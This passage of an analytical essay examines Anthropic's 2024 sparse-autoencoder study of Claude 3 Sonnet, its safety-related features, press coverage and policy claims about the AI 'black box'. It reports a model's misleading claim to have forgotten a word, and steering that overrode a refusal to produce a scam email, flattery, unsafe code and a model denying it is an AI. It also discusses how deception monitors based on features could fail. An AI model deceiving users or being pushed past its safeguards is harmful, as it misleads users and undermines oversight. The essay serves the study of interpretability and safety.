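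The researchers then looked at which features were active just before the model's final answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. The passages that activate it most strongly are about people who are torn, such as a man in "a terrible quandary" and a computer hobbyist with mixed feelings about a lawsuit. Its neighbours in the dictionary include features for trade-offs, opposing principles and guilt, and Anthropic also mentions logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" in its public summary. When the researchers clamped the feature to twice its maximum before the final answer, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not actually forget things. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

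It's debatable whether the original answer was deception. Zvi first found the example strange because he thought Claude ought to go along with such a request. He cites Davidad, who pointed out that the default answer was obviously dishonest. Zvi agreed, but called it dishonesty in the "social fiction game-playing sense". People often do the same, as when someone says "forget I mentioned it" and a friend answers "already forgotten". Both understand the answer as a promise not to bring the subject up.

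However, a user who doesn't know how language models work might believe the answer, and might have asked because the word was a password. That makes the answer misleading, and whether to call it a lie may not matter much to a safety researcher, but it does matter for the claim about intention. The steered model's explanation shows that Sonnet can describe its own memory correctly, but not that this description played any part when the unsteered model gave the false answer. A person can also say something untrue without thinking, then give the right answer when made to consider it.

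The activity of the conflict feature is suggestive, because a model about to say something it represented as false might well have such a feature active. But the feature might instead be responding to a request that is impossible to satisfy, or it might also be active before honest answers to awkward requests. The researchers could have looked at cases where the model openly admits that it can't do what the user wants, but they report no such comparison.

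The case study supports the steering claim for two features and one kind of request. The heading also mentions detection, but the evidence for that is very thin. The researchers already knew that the answer was false when they looked for active features, and they give no error rates for the conflict feature. The steering result also makes the feature awkward to use for detection, because the answer was false at the feature's ordinary level and became true at twice its maximum. A monitor that treated more conflict as a sign of more deception would have given its strongest warning for the honest answer.

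The researchers remark that they might not have predicted that the conflict feature would be active. They count such surprises as an advantage of sparse autoencoders over linear probes, which require someone to choose the property beforehand. Their point is fair, because the feature gave them a new hypothesis about why the model claims to forget, which they could then have tested on other requests.

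### Bias, flattery and hatred

Most of the other safety experiments follow one pattern, a single request answered with and without steering.

| Feature and strength | Request | Ordinary answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias awareness, 5× | Complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question | Five versions, three with "she" and two with "he" | Two versions, both about a woman, with a comment on stereotypes |
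| Sycophantic praise, 5× | Comment on the user's "new" saying, "Stop and smell the roses" | The saying is old and goes back at least to the 1800s | The user is an "unmatched genius" |
| Scam emails, 10× | Write an email asking for money | Refusal | An urgent appeal for $1,000,000 |
| Unsafe code, 5× | A short program that copies text | Correct program | Program that sets aside one byte too few and never frees the memory |
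| AI assistant, −2× | Say who you are | An AI created by Anthropic | A person who is here to help |

Each row supports the steering claim. Each also gives some support to the representation claim, because the output fits a label that came from other text. None of the rows shows how well the feature would detect the behaviour, or whether the model tends towards it without steering.

In the nurse example, the feature's top passages discuss the imbalance between men and women in jobs such as nursing and dental hygiene. With the feature turned up, the model dropped the male nurses from its examples, then explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated, that there are many male nurses and that stereotypes can influence how people talk about jobs. One could call the answer more biased because of the pronouns, or less biased because of the explanation. The researchers named the feature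 "gender bias awareness", which covers both readings. This is also one of the two cases where the rival direction steered about as well as the feature. One sentence about a nurse isn't enough to show how steering affects bias in general, which Anthropic examined in a later study.

The passages that activate the "sycophantic praise" feature mostly show courtiers and servants flattering their masters, and the steered answer is in the same style. In ordinary use, the sycophancy that causes trouble is less obvious than flattery, because the model simply agrees with a user who is wrong. The experiment produced some of this too, as the steered model accepted the user's claim to have invented the saying, while the unsteered model corrected it.

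Turning up a feature for flattery led the model to give a false answer, and turning down a feature for AI assistants led it to say that it was a person. Golden Gate Claude falsely denied having mentioned the bridge. Steered models, at least, can make false statements without anyone turning up a feature labelled "deception", so anyone who monitored only features with that label would be relying on an untested assumption about how models come to say false things.

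The researchers clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, although they typically used multiples between −10 and 10. The model alternated between racist abuse and disgust at its own abuse, and wrote that it should be "eliminated from the internet". The researchers found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". They warned that the result doesn't mean the model would say racist things in normal operation, since steering forced it to do what it had been trained to resist.

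That warning is right, and it suggests a simple explanation for the alternation. Steering pushes the model towards slurs, while its training makes it object to slurs, including those it has just written. Zvi had not predicted the result but thought it made sense for a model with this sort of training. The team had a feature labelled "internal conflict" from the "forget" case, but they don't report checking whether it was active while the model was condemning itself, so "internal conflict" here describes only how the text reads.

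### What the researchers warned about

Templeton and colleagues did not find it surprising that these features exist. Language models can already lie, flatter and write abuse, especially when users get around their safeguards, and the text they learn from is full of betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. Zvi went further, arguing that such features have to exist because a model with no representation of deception would be very bad at predicting what people write. He thought the researchers' warnings against reading too much into the features were unnecessary, though he understood why they had included them.

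The researchers also state that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. This applies to their case study too. They hope that people will one day be able to tell reliably whether a model is lying, and they present the work as a step towards that. They find it more interesting to ask when the features become active. They would like to know what happens when users try to break the model's safeguards, when someone asks the model about its goals, and in models deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden signal.

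One of the paper's results shows why a feature's topic is a poor guide to its role. The researchers asked the model how to make methamphetamine, and it refused. The feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the refusal was a general feature for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Someone who saw only that a harm feature was active might have concluded that the model was about to do something harmful, when the feature was helping it to refuse.

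The same caution applies to the features that are active when people ask Claude about itself. The researchers used four questions, such as "How are you doing?" and "What's going on in your head?", and removed any feature that was also active on a question about the weather. The twelve strongest remaining features included ones for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, being trapped, ghosts and souls, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. They also included features for service workers doing their jobs, quotation marks, and statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions. Most of these are relevant when a model is about to explain that it is an AI without feelings. Besides their warning about malicious goals, the researchers point out that active features for consciousness do not show that the model is conscious, and that how the model uses any of these features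 remains unclear.

Neither the autoencoders' training text nor the collections behind the labels contained conversations between a user and an assistant, although the steering experiments used that format. Templeton and colleagues class this as a superficial limitation, and take it as a good sign that the features worked in conversation anyway. The gap may be more serious for deception, because the case that matters most is an assistant misleading its own user. If this is rare or absent in the training text, the rule about frequency gives no reason to expect a feature for it. A general feature for people deceiving others might also respond to that case, but someone would have to check.

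### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI found counterparts for only 7 of the 22 safety-related features listed for the largest dictionary. This matters because if a dictionary lacks a feature for some kind of deceit, inactive deception features are little evidence that the model isn't being deceptive in that way.

The list supports the commenter's objection that it was probably incomplete. Five of the 15 features without a counterpart are under the heading "Situational awareness", which includes features for spying on someone and suddenly feeling uneasy. The researchers listed only features from the smallest dictionary under that heading and none from the largest, so the missing counterparts may only reflect what they chose to print.

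The count also depends on how strictly one matches descriptions, and another reader could easily arrive at five or ten. AIZI generously paired "people planning terrorist attacks" with a feature for bomb-making and terrorist tactics. But he left the "betrayal, double-crossing" feature unpaired, though the feature for treacherous turns is a reasonable match for it. The scam-email feature is also a reasonable match for phishing attacks.

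AIZI accepted that the list might be incomplete, but wondered how the researchers had found the features on it. Some came in pairs, one from each dictionary, which random checking would be unlikely to produce. Searching with prompts may explain the pairs, since a prompt about biological weapons would probably bring up a feature in whichever dictionary the researchers were using. A proper test would be to run the top passages of all 22 features through the large dictionary and see which of its features respond.

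The concern behind the tally remains even if the number is wrong. Templeton and colleagues raise a version of it, saying that some results might change if another dictionary grouped the fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty differently. They had seen no evidence of this but did not rule it out.

### The version of May 2026

The 2024 web version has no abstract. It opens with a few paragraphs of introduction, which include the warning that knowing about lies is not the same as lying. In May 2026 the paper also appeared, with an abstract, on a public archive of research papers. Both versions contain the same safety experiments and the same caveats about them.

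The researchers write in the abstract that they found features representing deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias, and that manipulating these features influences the model's output. These are the representation and steering claims, and the researchers make neither of the other two in the abstract. They end it by acknowledging that the set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

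The change helps the many people who read only the abstract, because they now learn of two serious weaknesses that appeared mainly near the end of the 2024 text. The second weakness affects even the best supported claim, because a feature that doesn't match the model's own computation may be partly a product of the autoencoder. But the abstract leaves out the warning about lying, which readers would most need when they see the words "features representing deception".

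## How the press reported the findings in 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is long and technical, and most people who heard about it in May 2024 probably did so through the news. Anthropic published a summary for general readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, on the same day as the paper, and journalists took many of their examples and some of their sentences from it. A reporter could therefore make a mistake by misreading the paper or by accurately repeating a claim that the summary had overstated.

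### Anthropic's summary

The summary makes stronger claims than the paper in at least three places, most importantly on steering. Because turning features up had changed Claude's answers in matching ways, Anthropic concluded that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. Templeton and colleagues are less sure in their list of limitations. They could measure how well an autoencoder met its training objective, but thought it unclear whether that objective captured "the fundamental thing we care about".

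The gap between Anthropic's summary and the paper is narrower than it looks, because elsewhere in the paper the researchers call the steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. Anthropic included the hopeful passage in its summary and left out the doubtful one. Near the end of the summary, it does concede that knowing a model's representations doesn't tell us how the model uses them, and that researchers still have to find the circuits through which features affect one another. The two statements are compatible, since researchers can know that a part matters without knowing what it does, but a hurried reader would probably remember only the word "faithful".

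The summary also differs from the paper on safety testing. Templeton and colleagues describe "one hope" for interpretability, that it could serve as a "test set for safety" and show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They add that this would require the analysis to hold for inputs unlike those they developed it on. The summary states that the techniques "can provide" such a test set and omits this condition.

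The third is the opening claim, that Anthropic had identified how Claude represents millions of concepts. The dictionaries did contain millions of live features, but the team inspected few of them closely. To test how interpretable ordinary features are, it compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features did much better, but that doesn't show that the team had identified millions of concepts. Several features can also share one concept, as the eleven for San Francisco do.

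Anthropic kept other caveats in its summary. It wrote that the feature for sycophantic praise doesn't mean Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be", which plainly restates the paper's distinction between what a model can do and what it does. The summary ends with the main limits of the work: the features are a small subset of what the model has learned, finding all of them would cost too much with current methods, and Anthropic has yet to show that the safety-related ones can improve safety.

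Anthropic's summary says surprisingly little about deception. Its list of potentially problematic behaviours with matching features consists of power-seeking, manipulation and secrecy. The word "deception" appears only once, in "flowery deception", a description of the flattering answer about stopping to smell the roses. The summary also says the method might one day help to monitor AI systems for deceiving the user. A journalist who worked only from the summary would not have seen the features for deceit or the paper's warning that knowing about lies is different from lying.

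### What the reporters wrote

The headlines were mostly restrained, and none of those cited here mentions deception. The New York Times ran the modest *A.I.’s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious*, with a subheading about researchers who "claim to have found clues". In TIME, Perrigo (2024) followed *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* with "A New Discovery Could Change That". Steven Levy's article for WIRED, also available on nhac.vn as *AI Is a Black Box*, credited Anthropic with having "Figured Out a Way to Look Inside". The boldest headline was Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), although the article's first sentence narrows this to "portions of the 'mind'".

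The technology sites VentureBeat and Gizmodo also covered the paper, and GZERO Media, a company that mainly follows international politics, ran a short item titled *Looking inside the black box*. These bring the total to seven English-language outlets. They were chosen as examples, not at random, so they show how the press could present the findings but not how common each kind of presentation was. The table compares six of the reports. For The New York Times, it uses Kevin Roose's *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), a shorter version of his article that ran in the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

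| Report | Findings | Control over the model | Limits mentioned | Doubtful or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, short version | Roughly 10 million features, some linked to deception or gender bias | Turning features on or off changes behaviour, for example towards flattery | A "hopeful sign" that large-scale interpretability might be possible | Features active "whenever" their topic came up |
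| Perrigo | Millions of features, including bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation | Suppressing each of these changes behaviour, and suppressing "unsafe code" gives harmless code | Early research, most features still missing, use for safety unproven | Suppression results that go beyond the examples in the paper's main text |
| Axios | "Millions" of features, a fraction of the whole | Researchers can adjust the model's "dials" without retraining | Cost, incompleteness, possible misuse, a new catalogue perhaps needed for each model | Headline broader than the article |
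| VentureBeat | Millions of features, including code errors, gender bias awareness and secrecy | "A little like AI mind control" | Very early and limited in scope | Sentences from the summary credited to the paper, and a total of "billions" of features |
| GZERO Media | 10 million features | Turning features on or off, with "much more control" to come soon | None | The 10 million credited to Anthropic's post, which has only "millions" |
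| Gizmodo | Millions of features, in a passage quoted from WIRED | None described | Anthropic may have business motives | The paper described as explaining why Claude "chooses" its subjects |

Most of the errors are small. For example, VentureBeat attributed the line about the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern model to "a new paper out today", but it comes from the summary, which is a company announcement. The error doesn't affect the facts, but it makes the company's statement look like a research finding.

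Outlets reported different numbers of features. Roose reported roughly 10 million, while Josh Batson, one of the paper's researchers, told WIRED that there were "on the order of 17 million different concepts". The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, and the three dictionaries together have about 15.5 million. Both reported figures are the right order of magnitude, but 17 million can't be a count of different concepts, because the dictionaries overlap and contain several features for some concepts. GZERO Media probably took its figure from The New York Times, since it also quotes Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist, from that article.

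VentureBeat's "billions" is harder to trace. The site presents it as Anthropic's own comparison between the number of features found and the number in today's largest models. Templeton and colleagues write that they have no estimate of the total but suspect they are orders of magnitude short. The figure is a reasonable guess, since a hundred times 12 million is 1.2 billion, but VentureBeat reported it as a finding.

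Roose wrote that one feature was active whenever someone asked Claude to talk about San Francisco. That is a claim about sensitivity, or how reliably a feature activates when its subject comes up. The researchers had systematically measured only specificity, or how reliably the subject is present when the feature activates. Confusing the two hardly matters for a city, but with a feature for deceit it would lead someone to conclude from an inactive feature that the model is being honest.

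A caveat can also be lost when an article is shortened, without anyone misunderstanding it. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, said in The New York Times that "lots of other challenges" lay ahead, though the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Business Standard's shortened version omits this remark but includes Olah's hope that the features would make arguments about bias, safety risks and autonomy more productive.

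WIRED has the best short account of where labels come from. Batson explained that the features "don't come out labeled for our understanding", so the researchers look at when each pattern appeared. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, however, Levy calls the millions of features "a sort of Rosetta Stone" for decoding Claude. The Rosetta Stone was useful because scholars could already read one of its languages and knew that the texts had the same meaning, but nobody has a parallel text like that for a language model.

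Some of the livelier coverage suggested that someone had outwitted or persuaded Claude. VentureBeat wrote that the researchers had "duped" it into drafting a scam email. They asked for the email openly and overcame Claude's refusal by clamping a feature at 10 times its highest observed activation. "Mind control" is closer to what happened, though the term implies that Claude has a mind.

Of the six reports, only Roose's lists deception among the features. Perrigo raises it as a future danger, in which an AI is clever enough to hide its abilities from its makers, and VentureBeat describes the scam email as "deceptive". None of the six claims that Claude was planning to deceive anyone. Of the four claims about a deception feature, the reports concern the two that the paper's experiments address, representation and steering.

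### TIME and the suppressed features

Perrigo makes stronger claims about control than the other reporters. He writes that the researchers found a feature for unsafe code, that stimulating it made Claude write code with a security flaw, and that suppressing it made Claude write harmless code. He also lists other features, including ones for bias, fraudulent activity, toxic speech and manipulative behaviour, and says that suppressing each of them changed what the model did.

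The first half matches the paper, in which the model wrote a program that set aside too little memory when the unsafe-code feature was set to 5 times its maximum. The second half is harder to match, because the safe program that the researchers print beside the flawed one is Sonnet's answer without steering. They also turned *up* the features for gender bias, scam emails, hatred and secrecy, the last of which is their steering example closest to manipulation.

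The direction matters because clamping adds only the difference between the value the researchers set and the feature's current activation. Switching off an inactive feature changes nothing, since both values are 0. If a model is already writing safe code with the unsafe-code feature inactive, setting the feature to 0 is not what makes the code safe. Clamping it to a negative value would change the model's activity, but it would take an experiment to show whether the code improved.

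A test of whether suppressing the feature makes Sonnet safer would begin with programming tasks on which the unsteered model writes vulnerable code. The researchers would suppress the feature, count the vulnerabilities again and check that the programs still worked. The main text of the paper reports no such test. Experiments that make a safe answer worse show that a feature affects the output, but they do not show that suppressing it would improve bad answers without spoiling good ones.

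Two examples in the main text turn a feature down. Suppressing the AI-assistant feature made the model describe itself as a person. Setting the feature for programming errors to −5× made the model ignore a misspelt variable, and when the researchers added an extra prompt marker at the end, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depended on the details of the prompt. It is the closest example in the main text to the harmless code Perrigo described, and he may have conflated the two code features.

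Perrigo's account still isn't necessarily wrong. He interviewed both Olah and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and either could have told him about experiments that aren't among the published examples. He also quotes a summary of the findings in which Anthropic calls the ability to manipulate features "a promising avenue for directly impacting the safety of AI models". That sentence isn't in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, so he had other material from the company. *Mapping the Mind* does include the general claim that researchers could amplify or suppress features to see how Claude's responses changed, and Roose, VentureBeat and GZERO Media all repeated some form of it. This general claim is true, but the published examples don't support Perrigo's specific claims about unsafe code, bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation.

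TIME covered the most important safety question better than several of its competitors. Perrigo reported the researchers' caution that more study was needed to determine whether anyone could reliably manipulate these features to make a model safer. Axios left this out, though its section on limits was otherwise careful. Perrigo also reported Olah's remark that researchers might one day be able to say whether models are safe or only appear safe, including his condition that this "would require a lot of progress".

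The most optimistic statement in the TIME article comes from Olah, who led the research team. He said that interpretability used to be "on its own island" and that the hope of connecting it with safety had seemed far off, but "I think that's no longer true". In the paper, the researchers write that they are still laying the foundations and have not shown any feature to be useful for safety. The two views are compatible, since a goal can get closer and still be far away. But a reader who concluded from the TIME article that safety applications were close would have got that impression from Olah.

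### Where the brain scan came from

TIME's coverage also included the comparison with a brain scan. Amodei told Perrigo that being able to intervene on the model suggested early progress towards something like "an X-ray, or an MRI". He said that people had until then learned about a model by talking to it, and that he wanted to examine it as an object, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone".

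Amodei was describing progress toward a scanner he hoped to build. Earlier in the article, however, Perrigo wrote in his own summary that the researchers had already developed a technique for "essentially scanning the 'brain'" of a model. The Axios headline three days later also uses the word "brain", although its word "map" is closer to Anthropic's own title than to Amodei's remark.

Amodei's reasoning also has a gap, because his evidence was that researchers could intervene on the model, whereas an X-ray or MRI scan doesn't change the patient. The steering experiments show that changing a feature's activity alters the output. A scan would have to let researchers draw a correct conclusion about the model from its activity, which is the detection claim. Doctors can rely on a scan because others have compared earlier scans with what surgeons or later tests found. Templeton and colleagues had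 no such record for any feature related to deceit.

The comparison also misrepresents what makes the work difficult. Brain scanners measure neurons' activity indirectly and blur many neurons together, so much of the difficulty is getting a good measurement. Anthropic can read every number inside Claude exactly, but it's hard to work out what the numbers mean.

Anthropic later made the same comparison in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for businesses, which likens dictionary learning to the MRI and EEG methods that neuroscientists use. The sheet refers to Golden Gate Claude in the past tense, so it must be later than the TIME article. In it, Anthropic admits that nobody understands how large language models work, and that one can tell what they are "thinking" only "to some limited degree".

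The section on benefits for customers is less guarded. Anthropic writes that it can "picture" techniques that warn about models "that are being deceptive", which is openly a hope. It also writes that its methods "promise an audit trail" showing how a model arrived at a particular answer. That would require an account of the steps between question and answer, whereas the 2024 dictionaries describe the activity at a single layer. Neither prospect is absurd, but a company deciding whether to use Claude in a regulated industry might easily assume it could soon buy such an audit trail.

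### Stephen Casper's criticism and the replies

Gizmodo warned readers that Anthropic, like other companies, could have business reasons for how it presented its research, and noted that anyone could read the paper and judge for themselves. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as scasper (2024), was much harsher on the day the paper was published. In *EIS XIII*, he praised its "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said he had begun to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's recent interpretability work better than practical safety did. By "safety washing" he meant research that serves more to win points with the media and governments than to make models safer.

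On 5 May, before the paper appeared, Casper listed ten things it might do and gave each a probability. The first, at 99%, was that people would look at the texts that activate features and judge whether they made sense. He judged that the paper did the first three things and none of the other seven. He scored it by adding 1 − *p* points for each item it achieved and subtracting *p* for each it did not, where *p* was the probability he had given that item. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

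The score looks damning until one works out what it means. Adding up the ten items gives

$$3 - (p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{10}) = -0.74$$

so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74. He had expected the paper to do between three and four of the ten things, and it did three. As he says himself, everything he thought more likely than not happened and everything he thought unlikely didn't. This speaks well for his forecasting, but it is a thin basis for disappointment in the paper.

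A later Manifold market on the same list, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, set a higher bar. It would resolve to "yes" only if someone publicly achieved at least eight of the items by late May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet. It resolved to "no", but seven out of ten would have had the same result, so this only weakly supports Casper's view that the method was slow to prove itself.

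Casper's stronger argument was that the paper showed attractive examples but did not show that sparse autoencoders beat other methods at finding or fixing a real problem. When a commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked whether steering didn't count as a practical task, Casper replied that a better experiment would start with a list of changes chosen in advance, then use features to make them and compare the results with established ways of changing a model, such as further training. He granted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because a dictionary is expensive to train before anyone can use it.

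Casper is right about the first gap, because looking through millions of features and demonstrating the ones that steer well doesn't show how often the method would fail on a task chosen by someone else. He is slightly too severe on the second point, since an appendix to the paper compares seven features with directions built from one or two examples. But Templeton and colleagues agree that they haven't rigorously evaluated their features against other steering methods, and they leave open whether the advantage they found matters in practice.

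Casper also objected to how Anthropic promotes its results. He accused the paper of "motte and bailey" claims, where someone makes a bold statement and retreats to a modest one when challenged. One of his examples is the paper's first key result, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The statement is true if it means that some of the features are interpretable, and the researchers write when introducing their first examples that they only want to demonstrate that interpretable features exist. But the bullet point at the top of the paper doesn't specify "some" features or "one" model, so it reads as a claim about features and large models in general, although the team had studied only one large model.

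Casper also complained that Anthropic doesn't submit such work to peer review, that it and its employees promote each paper with a string of posts, and that it seemed to have "orchestrated" the article in The New York Times. The company did plan its publicity. The researchers thank its communications team for helping to present the work to the public and its policy team for help with a two-page summary. TIME and WIRED had interviews ready on the day of publication, and Andreas had reviewed a summary for The New York Times. Universities and scientific journals do much the same with research they are proud of. Casper acknowledged that the newspaper had included useful criticism of the paper's limitations.

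In the most heated exchange, Casper blamed the way Anthropic presented its research for a viral claim that interpretability would be solved, and apparently for a statement to policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. He wrote this on the day the paper came out, so he can only have been talking about the publicity for earlier work. Another commenter, Cody Rushing, thought the criticism unfair and cited Olah's remark about other challenges and the paper's section on limitations. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda blamed the venture capital firm a16z, which had made the statement, and rejected the idea that Anthropic's hype had misled the firm.

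Casper called these points "basically fair", but asked where the misconception had come from if not from claims like the one about interpretable features. Another reader thought it at least somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their words would be harder to misuse. The press coverage of May 2024 gives Casper's theory little support. Reporters repeated Anthropic's enthusiasm, its examples and occasionally its exact sentences, but none of the six reports in the table claimed that anyone had solved the black-box problem. TIME, Axios and VentureBeat all said that the work was early or incomplete.

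## What legislators and officials were told

In 2023, months before Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told the American and British governments that the AI industry had solved the black-box problem, which is that people can see a model's answers but can't tell how it arrived at them. The firm was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI. Anthropic, by contrast, presented its research in 2024 as something that might one day make models safer. By 2025, Anthropic's chief executive was asking governments to act because nobody had solved the problem.

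### "Recent advances have now solved this problem"

In November 2023 a16z sent President Biden a letter that said "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", meaning the black-box nature of AI models. The signatories were Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. The firm later repeated the sentence in evidence to a UK House of Lords inquiry on large language models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes both documents. The book argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, so its writers have a motive to attack the claim, but a16z's wording is also on record elsewhere.

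Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made almost the same claim to the US Senate on 6 December 2023. He wrote in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that recent advances had "now solved this problem". The statement was for one of the closed-door forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held to prepare for AI legislation. Axios reported in *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) that this one was about "doomsday scenarios". Casado began by attacking "AI doomerism" and asked that decisions about AI be "grounded in factual, data-driven analysis". He named no study, company or model to support his claim about the black box.

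The claim is important to Casado's argument, although it comes at the end of a long paragraph. He argued that open-source software is safer because thousands or even millions of people can read every line and look for flaws. That argument is reasonable for ordinary software but much weaker for a language model, because the important part of what a developer releases is a file of billions of numbers. People who download the file can't check it for flaws by reading it, as programmers can with code. Casado's comparison with software therefore holds only if the black-box problem has been solved.

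Even if the problem had been solved, his conclusion that the advances ensured "the integrity" of open models would not have followed, because people who understand a model perfectly can still tamper with it. Anthropic mentioned in its May 2024 summary that researchers had found simple ways for anyone with a model's weights, the numbers in the file, to remove its safeguards.

Casado could have made a better case for open models by starting from the opposite premise, that nobody can yet explain how models work and so it helps to let outsiders study them. Tian and colleagues could measure how reliably features respond because Google had released Gemma 2 2B. AIZI could not check his count of missing features because only Anthropic had the full dictionary. Casado made a version of this argument himself in a passage on academic research.

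### What the claim could have rested on

The firm can't have been relying on the Sonnet study, because it didn't come out until May 2024. The most likely sources are the two sparse autoencoder papers from autumn 2023. Casado credited "the AI industry", which fits Anthropic's October 2023 paper better than the parallel work by another group.

That paper studied a tiny model, which Anthropic later called a "toy". It found features for things like uppercase text, DNA sequences and surnames in citations. Anthropic compared moving from that model to Sonnet with going from "a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn-V". Casado had defined the black-box problem as being unable to explain the reasoning behind a model's conclusions. Finding a DNA feature in a toy model doesn't explain the reasoning behind any conclusion, and Anthropic published no such results for a commercial model until the following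 May.

Stephen Casper suspected that Anthropic's publicity had led to the claim. The best evidence for his view is probably Anthropic's statement, in its October 2023 summary, that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science. An investor reading quickly might have thought this meant the hard part was over. But Anthropic was still describing an obstacle, so its statement is a poor excuse for telling a government that the issue was resolved.

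It's also possible that nobody at the firm thought about the sentence for long. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm's submission to the House of Lords, shares whole passages with Casado's statement to the Senate. In the section on national security, someone changed "U.S." to "U.K." in most places but missed one, so the firm told the House of Lords that "America's AI leadership is crucial". The sentence's appearance in all three submissions therefore looks like copying rather than three separate judgments about the science.

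### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In the comments under scasper's post, he also accused the firm of "bald faced lies to major governments". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who has worked on sparse autoencoders, expressed the more common view in 2024 when he said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

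According to If Anyone Builds It, Carmack later said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. If Anyone Builds It said that neither the firm nor any signatory was known to have corrected the statement with either government.

Nanda called the claims "lies", which implies that the firm knew they were false. Carmack's explanation suggests that at least one signatory hadn't read the text closely. That excuse is harder to accept after the admissions, since by then Casado and Carmack knew that two governments had been given false information.

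There is little sign that the claim persuaded the senators. In the *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer accepted that competition in the open-source community could help with safety, but only if the leading developers took a more modular approach. In May 2024, after hearing from more than 150 experts, he and three colleagues published the Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap*. It still referred to AI systems as "black boxes" and noted that this raises questions about whether the companies behind them are obeying existing law.

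A House of Commons committee came close to the opposite mistake when it wrote in *Governance of AI*, also from May 2024, that the reasoning behind some AI systems' recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". The members were worried because public policy depends on being able to check the reasons for a decision, and they doubted that a human supervisor could do this. Their concern was reasonable, but "unknowable" is a stronger claim than "unknown". In the same month, Templeton and colleagues traced some of Sonnet's answers partly to particular features. That is far from a full explanation, but it is evidence against the idea that one can never be found.

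### Anthropic's policy memo

Anthropic's summary of the Sonnet study ends with a link to a policy memo. This is presumably the two-page summary that the researchers thanked the policy team for helping to write. The memo is the most likely source of the remark about "a promising avenue" for safety, which TIME quoted without identifying the document.

In the document that TIME quoted, Anthropic also said that suppressing certain features might prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic hedged both statements with "may" and added that the research was still at an early stage. The word "soon" came from TIME, which wrote that the company was optimistic its findings "could soon benefit" its safety work. In the two sentences that TIME attributed to it, Anthropic gave no date and neither called for a law nor opposed one.

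The idea about jailbreaks is plausible, but the main experiments in the Sonnet study tested the opposite change, showing that turning a feature up can overcome a refusal, as with the scam email. Turning the scam feature down might make it harder to trick the model into writing scams. But Anthropic supposes that the feature also helps Claude recognise scam emails and warn users not to reply to them, so suppressing it might also make the model worse at spotting them. To find out, researchers would have to count how many jailbreaks still worked with the feature suppressed, then test the model on ordinary requests for help with suspicious emails.

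### An audit trail for regulators

In its information sheet, Anthropic promises businesses an audit trail under the heading "Regulatory Readiness". It writes that as regulation develops, companies will have to justify the decisions their AI systems make, especially in industries such as financial services. It also warns that the research is at an early stage and that much work remains before the techniques are practical.

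Anthropic is oddly cautious in writing that it "might be able" to manipulate features in future, since it had already done so with Golden Gate Claude, which the sheet describes a few paragraphs later. It is more confident about the audit trail, which it had not produced.

If a regulator asks a bank why its model turned down a loan applicant, asking the model might not give the bank a reliable answer. Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the Sonnet study, gave an example of why to a legal audience on the Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*). His team had studied how a smaller Claude model adds two numbers. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

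The researchers saw at least three processes running in parallel inside the model. One worked out the last digit, and the others estimated the size of the answer, one more roughly than the other. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of six gave 96. According to Batson, the model had learned to add by predicting text and had separately learned how people describe addition, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

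Batson distinguishes explainability, giving an account that makes sense to the listener, from interpretability, giving one that is mechanically correct. The loan applicant's regulator presumably wants a mechanically correct account, but could easily get one that only makes sense and not notice. A real audit trail would require tracing the model's internal steps for every decision. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the episode, pointed out that the researchers had used prompts of about 100 tokens, while the law professors he knew were uploading whole essays. A loan file would probably also be longer than 100 tokens.

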